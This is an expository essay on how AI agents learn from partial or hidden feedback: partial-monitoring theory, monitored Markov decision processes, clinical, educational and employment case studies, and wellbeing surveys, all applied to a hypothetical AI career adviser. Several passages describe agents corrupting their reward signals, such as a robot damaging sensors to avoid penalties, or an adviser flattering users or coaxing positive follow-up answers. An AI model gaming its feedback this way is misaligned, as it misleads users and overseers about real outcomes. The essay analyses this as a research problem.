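These figures are growth rates, not forecasts of total regret. The calculation dropped constants such as 1.4 and 5/7, and a real total could be several times larger. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) warns that the classification describes only how regret depends on the number of rounds, and that researchers understand the constants poorly. If the number of users rises a thousandfold, regret rises about 32-fold in an easy game, 100-fold in a hard one and 1,000-fold in a hopeless one. Regret per user therefore shrinks towards zero in easy and hard games, but not in hopeless ones.

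*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much more a learner loses to get information in a hard game. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper uses a spam filter to show how the size of this loss can change a game's class. The filter loses 1 point for each wrong guess, or it can answer "don't know", lose a fixed amount, and learn whether the message was spam. If that amount is more than half a point, regret over *n* messages grows as *n*^(2/3). If it is half a point or less, regret grows as √*n*, except that there is no regret when the filter loses nothing by answering "don't know".

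The equivalent threshold for the career adviser is 2/7, the loss from either kind of advice at the tie point. A company with enough users would therefore save more than three-quarters of its research bill by cutting the cost of a follow-up study from 1 to 0.25.

*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a service that has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. When the service sends a user the weak model's answer, it can find out whether that answer was right only by also paying for the strong model's answer, which the researchers assume is correct. As in the game where frank advice reveals the truth, the informative action is sometimes also the best one.

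Their version also lets the learner see something about each case before it acts, just as an adviser would know that the bookkeeper has a bad back. They measure regret against the best action for each kind of case, which is a harder standard than one rule for everybody. Regret still grows at the same rates. In hard games, their method usually takes the action that looks best but explores at random with a small probability. In easy games, the worse an action looks, the less often the method takes it. The guarantees hold only if the learner's model can represent the true link between a user's circumstances and the outcome.

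People's lives have more than two possible outcomes, and the division into four classes depends on the number of outcomes being finite. According to Di Gennaro and colleagues, earlier work by Lattimore shows that with infinitely many outcomes the exponent can take any value between 1/2 and 1. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) recovers the four classes for finite sets of actions when losses and signals follow a linear formula, but leaves the full classification open for actions on a continuous scale, such as how strongly to recommend a job. Even so, an agent cannot compare two actions that always produce the same signals if no other action provides evidence about them.

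### When the reward exists but is hidden

One round of these games doesn't affect the next, but advice changes what a user can do next and may affect whether the company hears from her again. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that allows for such effects. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing environment.) The plant-watering robot that stopped asking to see its reward was an application of the 2024 model.

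In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment produces a reward after every action, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank. The monitor has its own states, such as whether the agent's owner is at home or a sensor is working. The agent may be able to change those states, for example by asking for feedback, but it may incur a penalty for doing so. Its task is to maximize the total of all the rewards, including the hidden ones, minus any monitoring penalties.

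Parisi and colleagues describe a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. They say the robot should not conclude from missing feedback that all behaviour is equally good, or damage the sensors to avoid bad marks. A robot that counted missing feedback as zero would have a reason to do both, since zero is better than a penalty. Similarly, if users who regret a career change tend to stop writing, a career adviser that treats silence as neutral will underestimate the harm its worst advice does.

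A problem of this kind is *solvable* if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent could ever see, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, a *hopeless* problem, any policy might be the best one. The term is broader in partial monitoring, where a game is hopeless if the learner can't compare two actions that could each be best. An adviser in such a game might still learn a lot about other actions. For example, it might learn which nursing courses lead to jobs but never learn whether people are glad they became nurses.

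Even in a solvable problem, the agent has to explore in the right way. Many learning methods explore optimistically, assuming that anything untried may be excellent. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a case in which this fails. An agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pressed the button, it sees no reward and has no reason to revise that assumption. It needs to press the button first, even though the best policy never includes pressing it. Similarly, a company that already knew which advice was better would not need to pay for follow-up studies.

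*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that assumes the worst about rewards it can never observe. In the paper's example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After trying enough times to find out, it assumes there is a snake on the left and goes up.

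An agent that was pessimistic from the start would tend to avoid actions whose rewards are merely hard to observe, so the method alternates pessimism with a separate effort to observe every observable reward. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first limit on how much experience an agent needs in such problems. Earlier proofs showed only that the agent would eventually succeed.

Assuming the worst about hidden rewards is safe, but it could make an adviser too cautious. If the company can track people who stay in office jobs but loses touch with those who retrain, the adviser will avoid recommending retraining even when it would be the best option. And if every reward is hidden, every action looks equally bad, so the rule gives no guidance.

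The other approach is to guess the hidden rewards from the visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put their plant-watering robot in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. In theory this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot sees rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still learned to water properly in both halves.

They then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different. In the 2026 version of the work, Mohammedalamen and Bowling measured the failure by dividing the robot's average squared error on hidden rewards by its error on visible ones. The ratio was about 1 without the cacti and over two billion with them. It was so large because the robot predicted the visible rewards almost perfectly.

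A more cautious robot did better with unfamiliar plants. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting points. They then repeatedly drew ten at random and trained the policy to score better on the five, or the one, that rated it lowest. The resulting policies watered some unfamiliar plants up to five times less often than the original robot did, and still watered the ordinary ones. In this experiment, though, the monitored half also contained cacti, so the training included cases where watering a plant was a mistake.

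Some users of an AI career adviser may never report back. If they resemble the users who do, the adviser can reasonably extrapolate from the reports it gets. If they went silent because things went badly, the adviser will make confident mistakes about them, and measuring its accuracy on the users who report will not reveal those mistakes.

### What the mathematics takes for granted

Partial monitoring assumes that the learner has the table of losses before it starts, so somebody has to decide, for example, that putting a user off a good job is 0.4 times as bad as encouraging her to take a bad one. Suppose a fifth of the jobs are unsuitable. Flattery then loses 0.2 per user and frankness loses 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so flattery is better. But if someone thinks putting a user off a good job is 0.1 times as bad as encouraging her to take a bad one, frankness loses 0.08 and is better. People with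 these two views could agree on every fact about every user and still want different advisers, so no further signal would settle their disagreement.

The theorem also assumes that the signal table is fixed, so it does not cover an agent that can change what a signal means. Monitored Markov decision processes usually have a similar condition, called truthfulness, that the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it. For example, suppose 30 percent of jobs are unsuitable, just above the tie point of 2/7, so frank advice is better. If the adviser encourages its users to be positive in follow-up interviews, half of those in unsuitable jobs may say that all is well. The study would then show only 15 percent of jobs as unsuitable, and flattery would appear better.

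There are two more assumptions. One is that the signal arrives before the next round, so the learner can use it straight away. The other is that when a study finds a job unsuitable, the adviser learns the loss from both kinds of advice, including the kind the user didn't get. But a real follow-up shows only how she fared after the advice she received. To estimate the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise, the company has to compare her with similar users who got different advice.

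### Five tests

These conditions lead to five tests of whether an agent can get usable feedback on an outcome. The trace and attribution tests come from the definition of observability and the need for counterfactuals. The other three come from the theory's assumptions.

The outcome must leave a *trace*, which means that some available action must produce a signal that depends on how things turned out. Whether a user was offered a job meets this condition because the employer sends an email that she can share, but a disappointment she never mentions to anyone does not.

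The signal must come *in time* to improve decisions that matter. Job offers meet this condition because they arrive within weeks or months. It takes decades to find out whether a 25-year-old's choice of career will leave her with enough to retire on, so an agent can learn from that outcome only if an early measurement, called a surrogate, can reliably predict it.

The signal must be *attributable* to the action, so that someone can separate the agent's effect from everything else that happened. If a company shows vacancies in a random order to 10,000 users, it can measure how the order affects applications. Nobody can determine whether retraining made one particular bookkeeper happier, because that would require observing the life she would have had without it. A large experiment could at most estimate the average effect on people like her.

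The outcome must have an *agreed meaning*, at least enough that the people concerned would rank the results in the same order. Whether a student nurse qualified meets this condition. But if she takes a job that pays more and leaves her less time with her children, the people who set the reward may weigh pay and time differently, and then whether she is better off does not meet it.

Finally, the signal must *stay accurate once it is rewarded*, even though training then pushes the agent to raise it by any available means. A thermometer in the right room stays accurate if the agent is a thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off, because it can raise the reading only by warming the room. But an AI career adviser can earn more thumbs up by flattering people, so those ratings don't stay accurate.

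An outcome that fails a test now may pass it later. A company can often create a trace by paying for a survey, and it can make an effect attributable by running an experiment. It can't settle what counts as a good life in these ways, though more data may narrow the disagreement. An outcome that passes all five tests for today's career adviser could also fail for a more capable one, because whether a signal stays accurate depends partly on what the agent can do.

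## Outcomes that leave records, such as health, learning and income

Instruments and institutions already record much of what matters to people. A sensor can track a diabetic's blood glucose, schools keep exam marks, and governments often have records of who has a job. Some of Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards come from records like these. How well an agent can learn from a record depends on how soon the agent's actions change the record and on what else affects it.

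### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose down, but too much can lower it so far that they lose consciousness. *Diabetes Technology* describes a fully automated system in which a sensor sends glucose readings to a controller, which computes a dose in real time and sends the command to a pump. In some early studies, staff had to enter the readings and the pump commands by hand. Current sensors sit under the skin and take a reading every few minutes, so the controller soon has evidence of whether a dose was too large or too small.

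In trials, researchers judge these systems by how much of the time glucose stays within a target range, usually 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre. In *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, 29 adults were in range 65.6 percent of the time with their usual pump and 76.2 percent with the automated system, a gain of about two and a half hours a day. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a rise from 61 to 69 percent in 36 adults, although the system was working only 90 percent of the time. Their time below the range fell from 3.5 to 1.6 percent. The gain was larger in *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, where hospital patients were in range 36.4 percent of the time with usual care and 68.4 percent with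 automation. The range in that study started at 5.6 millimoles per litre.

In the first two trials, every participant tried both treatments. They could do this because glucose responds within hours and trying one treatment does not rule out the other, whereas the bookkeeper can choose only once.

The controller also has little opportunity to falsify the reading, since it can change it only by changing the insulin. Still, time in range is an incomplete measure of health. Readings of 3.5 and 2.0 both count as too low, though the second is far more dangerous, so trials report very low readings separately. Patients also want to avoid eye and kidney damage, which takes years to appear.

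### Prompts to walk

An insulin pump acts on the body directly, but an activity app depends on the user choosing to move more. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group got no prompts, another got random prompts, and a third got prompts based on a questionnaire they filled in at the start. In the fourth group, a learning agent chose one of six themes each day, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and sent the prompt in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was the percentage change from the person's usual step count before the study to their count over the next 24 hours.

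In the first month, the agent's users gained 296 more steps a day than people who got no prompts and 218 more than people who got random ones. In the second month, these leads shrank to 210 and 147. The researchers had chosen four second-month comparisons in advance as their main test, and none showed a statistically significant difference. The abstract presents the 210-step lead over no prompts, which was significant, as one of these four, but it was not.

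In the second month, the agent's users walked 490 more steps a day than before the study, but people who got no prompts also walked 289 more. A company that looked only at its own users would have credited the agent with all 490, though more than half of the rise would probably have happened anyway. The agent could still learn which prompts worked better, because it sent some at random and the general rise affected all the prompts.

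The results cover only 57 percent of the people who enrolled. Many of the others withdrew, wore the tracker too little, or turned out not to qualify. But step counts had at least one advantage over opinions, because 11 percent of exit survey respondents in the group that received no prompts still rated the prompts favourably for how well they suited them.

In an earlier, smaller trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect (*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). Daily steps rose by 19 percent among people whose text messages a learning algorithm chose, compared with 1.6 percent for random messages and 3.9 percent for a weekly question about mood. Participants' phones counted the steps, and nobody told participants when to carry their phones, so a message that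 got someone to carry her phone more would have raised the algorithm's reward even if she walked no further.

Agents like these also have to limit their experiments. HeartSteps, another walking app, used a reward based on steps in the 30 minutes after each decision, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023). That gave it several chances a day to learn, but *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that frequent prompts burden people, who may get used to them or stop using the app. If they stop, the agent no longer gets feedback from them.

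### Treating sepsis from old records

Experiments are harder still when a wrong action can kill. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Hospitals have recorded the doses that thousands of patients received and whether they survived, so researchers have tried to learn better doses from these records alone.

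The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and others published in 2018. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients and divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that the system sorts patients into 750 states and looks for the treatment, out of 25, that would most reduce deaths in each state. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (2021), Brant, Kennedy and colleagues trained a similar policy on records from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals, with rewards designed to maximise survival at 90 days.

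Survival is one of the clearest signals, but the records only show who survived on the doses doctors chose, and the algorithm's policy would often choose different ones. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* notes that patients in the AI Clinician study survived most often when their doses were closest to those the AI Clinician recommended. This is weak evidence that the recommended doses save lives. Doctors may depart from them mainly when a patient is getting worse in ways the records don't capture, and such patients are more likely to die whatever dose they receive.

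Researchers can try to estimate how an untried policy would have performed by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match it. This technique is called importance sampling. If doctors gave a certain dose to one patient in ten and the new policy would give it to everyone, each patient who received it counts ten times. When treatment involves *T* decisions, a patient's weight is

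*w* = (*p*₁/*q*₁) × (*p*₂/*q*₂) × … × (*p*ₜ/*q*ₜ),

where each *p* is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the dose the patient got, and each *q* is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated survival rate is the weighted share of patients who lived.

When treatment involves many decisions, very few patients get the dose the new policy recommends every time. Suppose the policy recommends a single dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose half the time. Two days of treatment contain 12 four-hour blocks, so about one patient in 2¹², or 4,096, gets the recommended dose throughout, which is about four of the 17,083 patients. A single death among those four would lower the policy's estimated survival rate from 100 percent to 75 percent.

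The method also requires the right values of *q*. An experimenter running a lottery knows them, but someone working from hospital records has to estimate them without knowing everything the doctor saw. Lee and colleagues' walking agent also learned by importance sampling, but the method was more reliable there because the agent made its own random choices and each prompt was a single decision.

Learning from the records can also lead to bad recommendations. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 criticism of policies like the AI Clinician's. Common treatments have poor average results among the sickest patients because so many of these patients die. A rare treatment may look much better because a few patients who received it happened to live. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best estimated result may then recommend the rare one, even if it is dangerous.

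In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) question whether survival is always the right reward. They argue that for some frail or very ill patients sepsis is the natural end of life, and that counting every death as a failure biases models towards aggressive treatment. They also point out that earlier decisions affect the recorded outcomes. If doctors expect a patient to die and treat her less, she will probably die, and the data can't show whether she would have died even with full treatment.

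### Practice scores and exam scores

Schools keep records of students' practice work and exams, both of which could be used to measure learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot could raise students' practice scores but lower their exam scores. They ran the experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

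Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Others had a version that acted as a tutor, giving hints without revealing the answer, and a third group had no chatbot. Everyone then took a test without one. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who never had a chatbot:

| | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
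|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | No different |

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests in its abstract that students did worse without the ordinary chatbot because they had used it as a "crutch" during practice.

If a company had rewarded an AI tutor for practice scores, training would have favoured the ordinary chatbot over no chatbot, whereas rewarding test scores would have favoured no chatbot. Both records were accurate, and students with the chatbot did get more practice problems right. The tutoring version shows that a reward based on practice scores can more than double without any change in test scores. These chatbots weren't trained to raise practice scores, and such training would probably have widened the gap between practice and test results.

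The more useful record, which showed how students did without the chatbot, took extra effort to get because somebody had to take the chatbot away. A company whose students always have its tutor open would never get that record.

Different measures of learning sometimes agree more closely than this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined the results of many university studies and found that the effect of generative AI did not vary significantly with the measurement tool. A company would still have to check whether the same is true of its own product, and a test given on the day of the lesson cannot show what students will remember next year.

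### Jobs and pay

Employment records often continue after people lose interest in an app. Economists have long used data from a study of the US Job Training Partnership Act in which a lottery decided which applicants could get publicly funded training. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) learns a policy from 9,223 of these applicants, two-thirds of whom won access. It uses their education, previous earnings and total earnings over the 30 months after the lottery. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) uses the same study to learn a rule that assigns training to anyone whose previous earnings fall below a cutoff that depends on their education.

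Because a lottery decided who had access, the difference in later earnings between the two groups shows the average effect of offering training, but not of taking it, since some people declined. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) warns that unrecorded factors probably influence both who takes part and what they later earn. Someone determined enough to finish a course might have found a better job without it, and so might the bookkeeper.

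Swiss officials have used a tool called GeoMatch to help decide which of the country's 26 cantons to place refugees in. It learns from the employment records of earlier refugees and recommends the canton where each new one is most likely to find work. In 2018, its developers estimated from past data that such a system would raise refugees' employment rate in their third year from 15 to 26 percent.

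Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that estimates of this kind can be badly inflated. The usual method trains a model to predict how each person would do in each place, picks the place with the best prediction, and then uses predictions again to calculate the gain. Suppose a refugee's true chance of work is 20 percent in every Swiss canton, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 26 estimates will be close to 30 percent on average. Moving the refugee to that canton would seem to raise her chance of work by half, but her true chance would still be 20 percent.

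Choosing with one model and checking with another, trained on separate data, removes this kind of random error. It may not remove systematic errors that both models share, such as pulling estimates for rarely seen cases towards the average. Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than chance, and the usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent.

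The developers responded with evidence from the United States. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) recalculated the US gains with importance sampling and related methods. The estimates stayed about the same size, and most were statistically significant.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from 2,000 Swiss cases between 2020 and 2023, each an individual or a family. Half the cases, chosen at random, received GeoMatch's recommendation, and the other half received one that ignored employment predictions. Neither the officials nor the refugees knew which kind they had. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so GeoMatch could not raise employment just by sending more people to places with more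 jobs.

Refugees in the comparison group had a job in 22.3 percent of months over three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). In the 36th month, individual employment was 4.6 points higher, compared with the 11 points estimated from old records. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the trial had tighter quotas and the tool had less information about each refugee. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points from the policy officials actually used, and the gain measured in the trial was 3.9 points.

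The trial found no clear gain for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. The model was trained on job market data from before the pandemic. Its target was employment over three years, so complete results for those refugees arrived too late to correct it. Shorter-term measures might have helped, but the system did not use them.

Only about 2 percent of adults were missing from the Swiss register after three years. However, the register does not include wages, so a month in a badly paid job counted as much as a month in a well-paid one. GeoMatch also did not consider where refugees wanted to live.

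Research on French jobseekers suggests that the jobs people want can differ greatly from those a system learns to recommend from hiring records. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compared a system trained on past hires with one that matched vacancies to jobseekers' stated criteria. On average, the first system's top vacancy for a jobseeker ranked 2,027th in the second system's list, and the second system's top vacancy ranked 4,403rd in the first system's list.

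Hires were also too rare to show which system was better. In Bied and colleagues' first experiment, 18,947 people each saw ten vacancies, and only three hires followed. They therefore estimated a vacancy's value as the chance of applying, times the chance of being hired after applying, times the average gain to those who apply. They inferred this gain from people's decisions to apply, so it reflects what jobseekers expected of a job before doing it.

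The career adviser could learn from a salary record that a user has work and what it pays. Suppose the bookkeeper earns $48,000 for 1,800 hours a year, and later earns $56,000 for 2,160 hours as a nurse. The company sees a rise of $8,000, but her hourly pay has fallen from $26.67 to $25.93. If she also spent two years training without a salary, she gave up $96,000, which would take 12 years to recover at $8,000 a year, even before fees and tax. But if bookkeeping wages fell in the meantime, retraining may have been a better choice than it appears from these figures.

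### Applying the five tests

| Outcome | Trace | In time | Attributable | Agreed meaning | Accurate once rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | Yes, from a sensor | Minutes to hours | Yes, one person can try both treatments | Mostly, if very low readings count separately | Yes, if the agent can only adjust insulin |
| Physical activity | Yes, while people carry the device | Minutes to a day | Yes, if some prompts are random | Yes for steps, less so for fitness | Partly, since carrying the device more also raises the count |
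| Surviving sepsis | Yes | 90 days | Not reliably from old records | Not for patients near the end of life | Hard to fake, but may reward prolonging suffering |
| Learning | Yes, from a test without the AI | Hours to months | Yes, on average, in a randomised experiment | Partly, since a test covers only some of what people want students to learn | Partly, since an agent can drill students for the test |
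| Income | Yes, from official records or the user | Months to decades | Yes, on average, with a lottery | Yes for money, not for whether someone is better off | Partly, since longer hours also raise pay |

All five outcomes leave a trace, and most of the difficulty is in meeting the other tests. When two careers seem equally suitable for a user, the career company's adviser could choose at random which to suggest first and record the probability. With users' permission, the company could then link their accounts to official earnings data, which, unlike its own records, would keep arriving after they stopped using the app. Over several years it could learn how the adviser's suggestions affect pay on average, but it would have to ask the bookkeeper whether she is glad she became a nurse.

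## Wellbeing and the reports people give of it

When the career company asks the bookkeeper how she feels about her life, her answer is a signal and her wellbeing is the outcome. How well her answer reflects her wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers still disagree about that.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

In philosophy, a person's wellbeing is whatever is good for her in itself. Wealth doesn't count because it is valuable only as a means to something else (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises and traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

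According to hedonism, the best life for someone is the happiest one, which usually means the one with the most pleasure and the least suffering. According to desire theories, it is the one that best fulfils that person's desires. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

Suppose the bookkeeper retrained and has now been a nurse for six years. On an average day she enjoys herself a little less than she did in the office. But she most wanted work she could be proud of, and now she has it. She has learned a great deal and made two close friends on the ward. She has also hurt her back, and she sees less of her children.

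A hedonist would say retraining made her life slightly worse. A desire theorist would probably say it made her life better, because she got what she wanted most. An objective list theorist would count the knowledge and the friends as gains and the injury and the lost time with her children as losses, and would have to weigh them against each other.

The three theories often lead to the same judgment in more extreme cases. If she had failed to find work and spent those years lonely and in pain, she would have been worse off according to all three. A career adviser that prevented such outcomes would be doing well under any of the theories, but a company that wants to train it to choose between two decent careers has to decide which theory to use.

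### What surveys ask

The OECD's current guidelines for national statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divide subjective well-being, or how people feel about their lives, into three parts. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of her life, such as how satisfied she is with it on a scale from 0 to 10. Affect is how she feels at a particular time. Eudaimonia is her sense that she is living well, which includes finding what she does worthwhile and feeling competent and autonomous.

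These parts match the philosophical theories only loosely. A hedonist would mainly want to know about affect. Life satisfaction is closer to a person's judgement of whether she has the life she wants. Questions about eudaimonia cover several things on objective lists, but a nurse may feel competent when she isn't.

A survey can measure life satisfaction with one question. Affect is harder to measure because it changes during the day. In momentary sampling, people receive phone prompts at random times and report how they feel right then. In day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes, record what they were doing and with whom, and rate how they felt in each. The OECD recommends asking about affect over 24 hours or less, because people's memories of longer periods can be biased.

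The bookkeeper's days might look like this before and after she retrained:

| | Hours as a bookkeeper | Hours as a nurse | Enjoyment, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Time with her children | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Her average enjoyment, weighted by hours, falls from 5.8 to 5.4. She enjoys nursing as much as bookkeeping, so the whole fall comes from the two hours she now spends at work instead of with her children. If a survey asked her to rate her life as a whole, her answer might still rise from 6 to 8 because she is proud of what she does.

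How a survey asks about wellbeing also affects the answers. According to the OECD, people report the highest wellbeing by phone, lower wellbeing in person and the lowest online, although the online difference may be small. Its guidelines advise putting wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions about income or employment status. An AI career adviser that asked users to rate their lives at the end of a conversation about a rejected application would go against this advice.

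The OECD also says that nobody should answer for another member of the household. By the same standard, an adviser can't replace a user's own report with a guess based on the tone of her messages.

### Noise, adaptation and scale use

People's answers vary even when their lives don't change much. In a 2008 paper, Alan Krueger and David Schkade reported on 229 women who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for a measure of feelings based on reconstructing a day, where 1 would mean that the first answers perfectly predicted the second. If nobody's life had changed in those two weeks, a correlation of 0.59 would mean that about two-fifths of the variation between people was noise.

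Averaging over a large group removes random noise but not the effect of adaptation. In a 2004 study of job loss, Richard Lucas and three co-authors used a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 people in Germany. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it stayed below its earlier level even after they found new work. A company that surveyed people a few months after a career change could therefore get a very different result from one that waited five years.

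Even with repeated surveys, a return to an old score is hard to interpret, because different changes in a person's life can produce the same scores. Suppose the bookkeeper rates her life at 6 before retraining, 8 in her first year as a nurse, and 6 again five years later. She may have got used to nursing and feel no better than she did before retraining. Or she may feel as good as she did in her first year as a nurse, but now compare herself with senior nurses and expect more from life before rating it an 8.

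People also use the scale differently. One user never gives a 10 on principle, while another gives a 10 whenever nothing is wrong. If the company assigns users to two advisers at random, both groups will contain similar numbers of each type, so the comparison is still fair. But random assignment doesn't help if an adviser changes how people use the scale, for example by constantly reminding them how much worse their jobs could be.

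### Bond and Lang's objection

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, question whether surveys can show which of two groups is happier on average. Surveys often offer ordered answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", but it is unclear how far apart those answers are.

Suppose 100 nurses and 100 bookkeepers answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
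|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Bookkeepers | 10 | 65 | 25 |

If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" score 0, 1 and 2, the nurses average 1.20 and the bookkeepers 1.15. But the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" might be twice the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". "Not too happy" would then score −1, and the bookkeepers would average 1.05 and the nurses 1.00.

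A common statistical method tries to avoid this problem by treating each answer as a band on a hidden, continuous scale and assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Say the method finds that bookkeepers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while nurses have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Bookkeepers then seem happier. Now replace each person's happiness *h* with e^*h*. Everyone stays in the same order, so the survey answers would be identical, but the top of the scale is stretched. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*,

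average of e^*h* = e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2).

This gives e^0.625, or 1.87, for bookkeepers and e^0.8, or 2.23, for nurses, so the nurses now rank as happier. Under this method, some stretching of the top or bottom of the scale will reverse the ranking whenever the two spreads differ, and they are almost never exactly equal.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including those on age, marriage, children and disability. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One finding came from Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that used a lottery to offer families help moving from poor neighbourhoods to better-off ones. Whether the move appeared to make people happier depended on whether happiness was assumed to follow a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so randomisation does not remove the need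 for such an assumption.

Critics reply that many of these stretches are implausible. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale very unevenly, whereas the evidence suggests they space their answers roughly equally. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the factors they examined. In 2022, Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods later, and that each point on the scale made a fairly similar difference. This fits equal spacing but doesn't prove it, since people's actions may not change in proportion to their feelings.

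Another reply is to compare medians, because stretching the scale never changes which of two medians is higher. In the bell-curve example, the median bookkeeper is happier than the median nurse on both scales. However, the median wouldn't change if an adviser made the unhappiest tenth of its users much unhappier. The OECD prefers to report the mean together with the share of people below a threshold, partly because medians on an 11-point scale change little when people's answers change.

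Bond and Lang's objection matters most when two advisers differ in how risky their advice is. If one steers people into careers that turn out either very well or very badly, those people's happiness will vary more, and which adviser ranks higher may depend on how the company interprets the happiness scale. The company can at least check whether its preferred adviser still ranks higher under several plausible ways of scoring the answers.

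### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose the company randomly assigns its users to two versions of the adviser and later asks how satisfied they are with their lives. Answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2. The company wants to detect an average difference of 0.1, which is what it would see if the better version raised one user in ten by a whole point and did nothing for the rest. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

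*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.1² ≈ 6,300 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Halving the difference to 0.05 would quadruple the number to about 25,000 in each group.

The company can reduce the number of people it needs by asking everyone the same question at the start and adjusting for their answers. With the correlation of 0.59 that Krueger and Schkade found, it would need about 4,100 people in each group. The reduction is smaller over longer periods because the correlation weakens. If only a quarter of users answer, the company must invite about 25,000 people per group to get 6,300 answers. Inviting more people will not correct the bias if the people who don't answer are the ones who regret their choice.

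Each comparison of two policies needs this many answers, so even if all 100,000 users answered, the company could make only seven comparisons with separate groups of users. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward for each attempt, but an effect of 0.1 can't be detected in one person's answer when answers vary by 2. Wellbeing surveys are therefore much better for choosing between two finished advisers than for scoring individual pieces of advice.

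### Experiments with chatbots

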